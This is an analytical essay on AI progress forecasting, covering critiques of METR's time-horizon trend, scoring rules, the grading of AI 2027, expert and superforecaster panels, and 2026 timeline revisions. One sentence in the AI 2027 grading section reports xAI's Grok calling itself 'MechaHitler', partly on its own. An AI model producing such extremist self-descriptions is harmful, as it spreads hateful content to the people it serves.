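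The flat stretch can't explain the fast growth in 2025, because the leading AIs' time horizons were by then above 30 minutes. The rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to Opus 4.6's 12 hours took 3.6 doublings in under a year, or one every 3.2 months. With Barry's adjusted figure of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, it took 2.4 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. Both rates are faster than the long-run rate. The flat stretch makes the 2025 growth look more impressive, since these doublings were harder than the ones just before. If METR's published horizons really track ability, the flat stretch hardly distorts them.

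Another explanation, from Lewis, is that steady improvement may have looked like a speed-up because the tasks changed. METR's shortest tasks, which take a few seconds, come from a different set from most of the longer ones, and the trend in scores bends upwards at about the point where AIs finish the short set. A longer task may be like a chain of short ones, so small gains in reliability have a larger effect on longer tasks. If an AI's success rate on single steps rises from 95% to 98%, its score on one-step tasks rises by only three points, but its chance of completing 20 steps in a row rises from 36% to 67%.

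Lewis's idea fits the data, but he hasn't shown that it is the cause. Someone could test it by fitting separate slopes to the two sets of tasks and checking whether the bend disappears. If he is right, the faster rate is the normal rate on long tasks, and forecasters should keep using it. But they would have one less reason to expect growth to fall back when reinforcement learning stops expanding so quickly.

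The human completion times could matter more. Kwa argued that errors in them have little effect on the doubling time, but Witkin replied that the errors may be larger for long tasks, where specialists save the most time. If people who know the work are five times faster on tasks as long as Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, that horizon should be 64 minutes, while the older horizons could still be right.

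| Trend measured from | Doubling time with 320 minutes | Doubling time with 64 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 6.1 months | 7.5 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 5.0 months | 7.7 months |

The long-run trend changes modestly, as Kwa said, but the speed-up disappears. The factor of five is only an illustration, but METR has timed people on just 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that this could distort estimates of the 2025 speed-up. The speed-up is likely, but its size will remain very uncertain until someone times more people on long tasks.

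### What each critic contributed

| Critique | New analysis of METR's data | Better estimates | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Yes, of 15 published horizons | No, fit not tested on new data | Implied ceiling of about 200 minutes, since passed |
| Nguyen and Fithian | Yes, of all task results | Yes, on unseen tasks | None |
| Moss | Yes, of all task results | Disputed for 80% horizons | Dates for each type of growth |
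| Barry | Yes, with many alternative curves | Yes, by giving all AIs one slope | None |
| shash42 | Some, using overall scores | No | None |
| Lewis | Some, comparing scores with horizons | No, doubts that a true scale exists | None |
| Witkin | No, checked documents and task lists | No | None with a number |

Nguyen and Fithian did the most careful work, but their corrections are largest for AIs of the GPT-4 era, so they barely change a forecast that starts from the latest horizon. Witkin's point about specialists could change the same forecast by years, though he did no statistics. His objection concerns data that METR has mostly not collected, while a better estimator improves the use of the data it has.

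Witkin weakened his case by concluding that nobody should update on the graph at all. He accepted that AI was getting better at software engineering, and his evidence supports a wider range of estimates for how fast it was improving, but not complete ignorance of the rate. In the comments at Transformer, a reader asked him to write down what he expected a better study to find, and suggested taking the predictions to METR or another group. Witkin said he would consider it.

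Ge and colleagues were wrong about the ceiling, but their S-curve gave readers a definite forecast that they could soon check. The next such check will take longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and Mythos, added in May, was still the last point on the graph when Nguyen and Fithian analysed it in October.

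## Scoring forecasts against what happened

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasters on the website Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June until 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, on which the best AI then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, about what they had expected for 2025.

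The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They expected AI to score 57.1%, and it scored 67.5%. Their forecast for video recognition was close, and they slightly overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool an AI.

The MATH score came from Minerva, a model its developers announced on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If they had waited one more day, the official answer would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have counted as too optimistic.

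Steinhardt had already thought the MATH forecasts were surprisingly high, so the result surprised him even more. He began registering his own forecasts, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the scores for June 2023. MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and MMLU reached 86.4%, at the 66th, so both were well within the range he expected. Hypermind's forecasters had raised their MMLU forecast too, but the result again fell far outside their distribution. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Eli Lifland, who later worked on AI 2027, gave the MATH result as one reason he had moved his median for advanced AI earlier, to about 2050.

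Steinhardt also graded his reasoning, which few forecasters do. He had listed in advance where gains on MATH might come from and how many points each source might add. He got most of the sources right but forgot that larger models usually train on more data, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects.

The results from 2022 seem to show that people should expect faster progress, but a year earlier they might have concluded the opposite. Open Philanthropy (2023) describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Anyone who had corrected for that by predicting slower progress would have done even worse on MATH.

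Later results support the lesson of 2022. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament on risks to humanity. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, subject experts gave the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, gave them 9.7%. The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their low AI forecasts therefore didn't come from a general habit of underestimating technological progress.

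### How scoring rules work

The Brier rule scores a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The rule is "proper", meaning forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 40% likely expects a score of 0.24 for forecasting 40%, 0.33 for forecasting 10%, and 0.49 for forecasting 90%.

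If the rule did not square the difference between forecast and outcome, it would reward exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has a 40% chance of happening would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 40% and only 0.40 for saying 0%.

In an invented example, two forecasters disagree about a milestone that arrives during 2026.

| Will it arrive by the end of | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Outcome | Early forecaster's penalty | Late forecaster's penalty |
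|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 60% | 1% | No | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 2026 | 70% | 10% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 2027 | 80% | 20% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 2028 | 90% | 30% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Total | | | | 0.50 | 1.94 |

At the end of 2025, the forecaster who predicted a later date looks much better, but a year later the one who predicted an earlier date does. Scoring forecasts at a single year can therefore reward the wrong forecaster, as almost happened with the MATH benchmark. Adding up the penalties over many possible dates scores each forecaster's whole distribution.

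The logarithmic rule scores a forecast only on the probability it gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier rule does. Before AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their Brier penalties are close, at 0.95 and 0.84, but the experts score clearly better under the logarithmic rule because they gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability.

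Many public scorecards use neither rule. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. Neither figure is a good measure of skill, because readers don't know how likely each prediction was to come true, and a forecaster can get 100% by predicting only things that are very likely to happen.

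### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario, so it has no probabilities to score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead estimated, for each numerical prediction, how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. In February they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. In July they added a note that newer data suggested about 75%, and in August their group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70% to 90%.

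The individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted that AI's score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

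The 65% comes from averaging within categories first and then across them. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had sound reasons for preferring the category method, which gave them the less favorable figure. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and they were much less sure what AI could do with a given amount of it.

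The time horizon shows even more clearly how much the score depends on the comparison chosen. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph that the group had published by mistake. A fair grader should report both figures, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did, because the first tests the model and the second tests what readers saw.

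The uplift grade has a different problem. In a METR trial in early 2025, AI tools slowed software developers down, and the forecasters then lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of the scenario. That left their estimate for late 2025 about equal to their original estimate for early 2025. AI Futures Project (2026) told a reader that this arguably makes the grade too harsh, since uplift did rise during the year. But the starting point was wrong, and the scenario's later numbers depended on it.

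By August the group had dropped its old 2025 predictions about benchmarks and computing, and had split uplift into two measures, one for public AI and one for AI inside companies. Dropping stale questions is reasonable when the aim is to measure the current pace. But the change from 65% to between 70% and 90% reflects both new evidence and a new list of questions, and only regrading the original list could separate the two effects.

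These choices affect dates less than they may appear to. In AI 2027, AI takes over coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. If the same pace continues, dividing 21 months by that pace gives the time from publication to that event.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | AI takes over coding |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category-based figure, February | April 2028 |
| 65% | Headline figure, February | December 2027 |
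| 75% | Mean of single predictions, February; also the July update | August 2027 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions, February | May 2027 |
| 90% | Top of the August range | March 2027 |

Using the most favourable figure in February instead of the headline figure brings the date forward by seven months. Assuming a constant pace matters about as much. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for that moved the start of the scenario's rapid takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028.

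A pace below 1 also doesn't mean that progress was slower than the forecasters expected. The scenario followed a path close to their modal year, whereas Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, about 63 months after publication. Stretching the scenario evenly to fit that median would give a pace of only a third. Reality has moved about twice as fast as that. (The comparison is rough, because a late median can also come from expecting trouble near the end.)

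The written predictions are harder to grade. The scenario predicted no AI incidents in late 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, except ones that users deliberately provoked. Then xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts and partly on its own. Lifland and Kokotajlo called this a potential counterexample without settling whether it was one. They judged most of the written predictions for 2025 to be on pace, but the August update recorded a clear miss on the prediction that China would be merging its AI projects and racing to acquire computing power in mid-2026.

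### Who was too slow?

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. A year and a half later, he compared several groups of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He thought people would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. On the scale used for AI 2027, that is a pace between 0.33 and 1.

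Much of Todd's evidence comes from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include leading computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he could score his own answers too.

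| Question | Forecasts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Median expert: 75% by 2030. Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030. Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | At least 33% by early 2026 |
| 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours. Superforecasters: 3.5. Public: 3. Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
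| Share of US work hours assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's overall conclusion survives a check against the panel's own reports, but some rows support it less well than others.

The programming row is based on very few problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed in December 2025, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. By either figure, the experts expected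 much slower progress than occurred, but each problem is worth almost seven percentage points.

Todd wrote that most people expected a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached it in April. That is true of the public's median forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports slightly higher medians for experts and superforecasters, and METR's May measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes fell just short of both. Those medians will probably still prove too low, since more than seven months of the year remained. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, so these forecasts were only weeks old. The superforecasters were also slightly more optimistic than the experts on this question, which doesn't fit Todd's ranking.

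The row on work hours might even show that the forecasters expected too much growth. The panel saw a starting figure of 2% for 2024, so a forecast of 4% meant that use would double. The researchers who had produced the 2% figure later replaced it with a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Growth from the midpoint of that range, 4.1%, to the observed 5.7% is only 39%. The panel seems to have underestimated the level because of bad data and overestimated the growth, although the range is too wide to be sure.

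Three of Todd's five panel forecasts fell within his intervals, and the other two were much too slow. He explained that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

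### The surprise in mathematics

The largest miss was in research mathematics. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions chosen in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. He had estimated a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

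The 2054 figure needs some care because analysts of surveys like this calculate the median from several answers per person. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that in earlier rounds, respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves. Different choices at either step give different medians, but none is likely to account for a gap of 28 years.

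The expert panel did better, giving a median probability of 60% that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or give substantial help in solving one, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 4% a year, compared with about 2% a year for the survey's 50% over 30 years. Both groups considered 2026 possible but unlikely, though the panel gave it about twice the chance.

In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy predicted that computers would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, because they had done so at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. A mathematician recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that people took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, and says the forecast now looks conservative. Szegedy deserves credit for coming close, but the same method could just as easily have predicted many things that never happened, so his success is a poor reason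 to copy it.

### Forecasts that were right or too fast

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. Whether AI has affected GDP depends partly on whether spending on AI counts. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US growth in early 2025. That growth came largely from such spending, whereas most predictions of economic transformation are about what people produce by using AI.

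The 421 people who answered an online survey about AI progress in 2025 were also fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. Most respondents came from the audience of AI Digest, a newsletter about AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
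|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a cybersecurity test | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, a test of using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated SWE-bench scores and predicted three times as much public concern about AI as there was. AI 2027 also expected public concern to grow faster than it did, which the August update called the scenario's biggest error. The update raised the possibility that the survey was the wrong one to use, since AI seemed much more prominent than it had a year earlier. That may be right, but the objection would be more credible if it had come before the result.

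The revenue forecasts were too low partly because they also started from a bad figure. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure that was months old, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, still well short of the actual revenue.

Some individuals predicted much faster progress than occurred. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem that year. No o-series model did, so McLau's forecast receives a Brier penalty of 0.36. But if the Navier–Stokes solution holds, AI solved a Millennium problem less than nine months after his deadline, and his view of near-term progress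 was more accurate than that of most researchers in the 2024 survey.

### Turning a loose claim into a test

Even careful forecasters run into trouble with wording. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months she decided she had been wrong, but she then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed, as she explains in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

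The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem when it summarized its panel's forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the panel gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. A critic noticed that the panel had instead answered which of three scenarios the world would most resemble. Someone could expect AI to fall well short of those achievements and still choose "rapid" as the closest scenario. The institute corrected the summary.

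Company predictions are usually much vaguer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research turned this into something people could check. He inferred from Anthropic's descriptions that such an AI could do three things, at least when it had enough context:

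- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do
- do virtually all the remote scientific work of almost any single company or laboratory
- do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He proposed that everyone count the prediction as false if AI obviously can't do any of these at the start of July 2027. Anthropic had given no probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%. His own estimate was 6%.

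A test in July 2027 comes too late for people who have to prepare, so Greenblatt also worked backwards from March 2027 to identify the signs that should appear before then. He compressed the AI 2027 timeline to 60% of its length.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do alone |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
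| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | | "Powerful AI" |

To compare the path with published data, he also suggested multiplying METR's 50% horizon by 0.5, because tasks inside a company are harder than METR's. Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon in February 2026, would then manage six-hour tasks, just short of the one-day tasks that the path requires in March. The sign for June requires a METR horizon of 160 hours, so the horizon would have to double about once a month for four months. It had recently been doubling every three to five months. METR's tasks stop giving reliable results at 16 hours, so nobody could use them to confirm or rule out the June sign.

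The other column depends on which estimate is used. In April 2026, a survey of Anthropic's staff put the speed-up in coding at four times, which was ahead of the path. In August, Kokotajlo estimated two times, which was behind it, and a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2 times. Greenblatt's signs would work better if he had also named the measurement that settles each one.

His own expectations were too cautious in at least one respect. He extended METR's trend to an 80% horizon of about three hours by the end of 2026, but AI had reached that by May. This doesn't vindicate Anthropic's prediction, which required much faster progress than METR has measured.

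Greenblatt was careful about what the final result would prove. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, that outcome is about 1.9 times as likely under his forecast as under the 50% assumed for Anthropic (0.94/0.5), which is modest evidence in his favour. If it does arrive, that outcome is more than eight times as likely under Anthropic's assumed 50% as under his forecast (0.5/0.06), which is stronger evidence in Anthropic's favour.

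### Why benchmark accuracy says little about later dates

The available data give little support for adopting the AGI date of whoever forecast the last two years best. In the survey about 2025, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 scored only slightly worse than those who expected it later, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The groups' benchmark forecasts differed somewhat, but not by enough for one year's results to decide between them. If the early group had given a result a probability of 55% and the late group 45%, seeing that result would raise an undecided person's confidence in the early group from 50% to 55%. Five such independent results would raise it to 73%. But results on five benchmarks provide much less evidence than five independent results, because the same few AI models set the records on all of them and a single advance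 in training can raise every score.

Epoch AI notes that Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away, disagree mainly about how much good benchmark scores reveal about AI's ability to replace people. Both could predict next year's scores perfectly and still forecast AGI many years apart.

The 2022 tournament tested the connection directly for a different long-run question, the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on questions that had resolved and their views of the risks by 2100. This doesn't settle whether more accurate forecasters would give better AGI dates, but it is a reason not to assume they would. Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Such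 a formula can be more accurate on short-run questions even though it doesn't predict when AI will replace researchers.

Results outside benchmarks are more informative. Todd had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to have new ideas, and many people expect AGI late for the same reason. In mathematics that gap turned out to be small, so people who relied on it should move their dates earlier. How much earlier depends on whether the same holds in other fields, since checking a proof costs much less than testing a drug or a business plan. Revenue is also useful evidence because customers pay for work they want done. It grew faster than even the AI Digest respondents expected, which is evidence against the view that AI improves only on tests.

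The expert panel had seen much of this by spring 2026, and it still forecast late dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The typical expert therefore gave roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050, and an unconditional median would fall several years later. The definition of AGI was strict. AI would have to outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel would have to agree that it had done so. The panel's poor record on FrontierMath is a reason to doubt these dates, but it isn't enough to determine how much earlier they should be.

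## How the 2026 forecasts were revised on new evidence

AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026, moving the dates earlier each time. The headline milestone in April and August was the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that fully automates coding. In November it was the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a harder milestone that requires an AI that can also replace a company's human researchers.

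| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April, median for AC | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April, median for AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August, median for AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November, SAR | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

### April: faster doublings and a lower threshold

Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the April change to new data and revised estimates. They switched to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need from three years to one.

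They didn't report how much each change contributed, but the toy forecast gives a rough idea. The table applies Kokotajlo's changes one at a time, starting from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025. In the last column, the doubling time shortens from 5.5 months at a 26-minute horizon to 4.7 months at Opus 4.6's 70 minutes.

| Change | Every doubling the same | Each doubling 10% shorter |
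|---|---|---|
| Old settings | November 2031 | February 2029 |
| Start from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February 2026 | September 2031 | December 2028 |
| Shorten the current doubling time to 4 months | March 2030 | July 2028 |
| Lower the threshold from three years to one | September 2029 | May 2028 |

The shorter doubling time accounts for more than two thirds of the shift on the steady curve and more than half on the other curve. Part of this reflects a change in measurement rather than new information about AI. METR's new set of tasks had cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 for the same AIs. A proportional cut would shorten a 5.5-month doubling time to 4.5 months, which equals all of Lifland's revision to the doubling time and two thirds of Kokotajlo's. If the new tasks are a better measure, the forecasters were right to correct for the old one.

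The lower threshold is harder to defend. Kokotajlo's reason was the "impressiveness" of Opus 4.6, whose long horizon had already changed both the starting point and the doubling time. To justify a third change with the same model, he needed evidence that it was more useful than its horizon suggested. The update mentioned that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February. But Opus 4.6 had just come out, so nearly all of that revenue came from earlier models. Lifland's median moved by well over a year without any reported change to his threshold.

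The group also gave some weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. If nobody at the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some people expecting it must count slightly in its favour. This reasoning is valid, but the evidence is weak because large companies will nearly always employ a few people who expect such AI very soon.

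### August: forecasting from uplift

By August the group had concluded that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasting an AC, because of the disputes over the required horizon and the shape of the curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to estimate when an AC would arrive, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to how fast programmers work, so the amount AI adds is uplift minus 1. The simple version of the method assumes that this amount doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the AC arrives. The added amount therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

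log₂(19/1) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 = 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. The next table changes one or two of the inputs.

| Inputs | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model's median case | September 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
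| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift is now 4 and the doubling time is 3.5 months | May 2027 |

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays the AC by only four months, whereas Lifland's and Kokotajlo's original horizon thresholds, 125 years and three years, were more than five doublings apart. But current uplift is much less certain than the current horizon, and changing the estimate of current uplift from 1.2 to 4 moves the AC date by 20 months. The method therefore shifts the disagreement from a distant threshold to the present level of uplift.

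### How far to trust staff surveys

Most of the evidence for rapid growth in uplift came from surveys of Anthropic's employees. Their average answer rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The group thought this was too fast to extrapolate because the last survey came after Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-run trend. They treated the rise as if it had taken about a year, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

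The forecasters expected employees to overestimate their uplift, but argued that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the bias was growing. This is correct if employees always exaggerate the added amount by the same factor. If they report three times the true amount, the real uplift rose from 1.08 to 2, and the added amount still grew twelvefold. But if the first survey was accurate and only the second was inflated threefold, the added amount rose from 0.25 to 1. That is only two doublings, and with the same correction for Mythos, each took more than six months. The bias could easily grow as a company's staff become more enthusiastic about its product.

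Other surveys suggest slower growth. In May, METR (2026) reported a survey in which people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The added value therefore doubled about every seven months. With that doubling time and Kokotajlo's other inputs, the AC arrives in early 2029. The same people forecast a multiplier of only 2.5 for March 2027, which implies a doubling time of 20 months. However, value differs from speed, and the median estimate of the speed multiplier was already 3.

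METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company used in February to argue that its AI could not automate research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR found that the survey was little evidence of low risk, and the same weaknesses would apply to using such a survey as evidence of fast progress. Timing people on similar tasks with and without AI avoids relying on self-reports. However, METR thought its own study of this kind had underestimated uplift, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part.

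### Three anchors that share a source

The revenue method fits a curve relating a company's revenue to its AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point increase in ECI score. The forecasters guessed how much revenue the leading company would have when it reached the AC, and used that guess to work out when this would happen.

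All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results. The update disclosed that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's output before choosing his uplift inputs.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker support than it looks, because Anthropic had a large influence on all of them. The staff surveys came from Anthropic, and its Opus 4.6 had one of the longest time horizons in METR's data. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the combined revenue growth of leading companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate would rise as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company sped up. The three methods also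 use the same projection of computing power, and one person chose the inputs to all of them. Independent methods would be less likely to all be wrong if Anthropic was having an unusually good year.

The authors differed in how much they allowed for such errors. Kokotajlo moved his model's date one month earlier, mainly because the AI 2027 scenario would put an AC in mid-2027 if slowed to the 75% pace the group had measured. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. Lifland made the same allowances as in December. His 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, whereas Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

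### METR's investigation at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks there. They held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

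METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI's performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence came mainly from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Growth in AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
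| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Same analysis with AI from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each AI's score. It leaves out the choice of which AIs to include and assumptions about how difficult the benchmarks are. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to what the public benchmarks show. The comparison also depends on the earlier period, when Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly, and on benchmarks that are increasingly saturated.

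The scores of later internal models made it harder to believe that Mythos was a single jump with normal progress before and after it. Analyzing METR's results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at public releases could argue for that view.

Forecasters also need to know how much of the speed-up came from AI. A company can also improve faster by hiring good people, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and METR's team was not unanimous about the overall pace.

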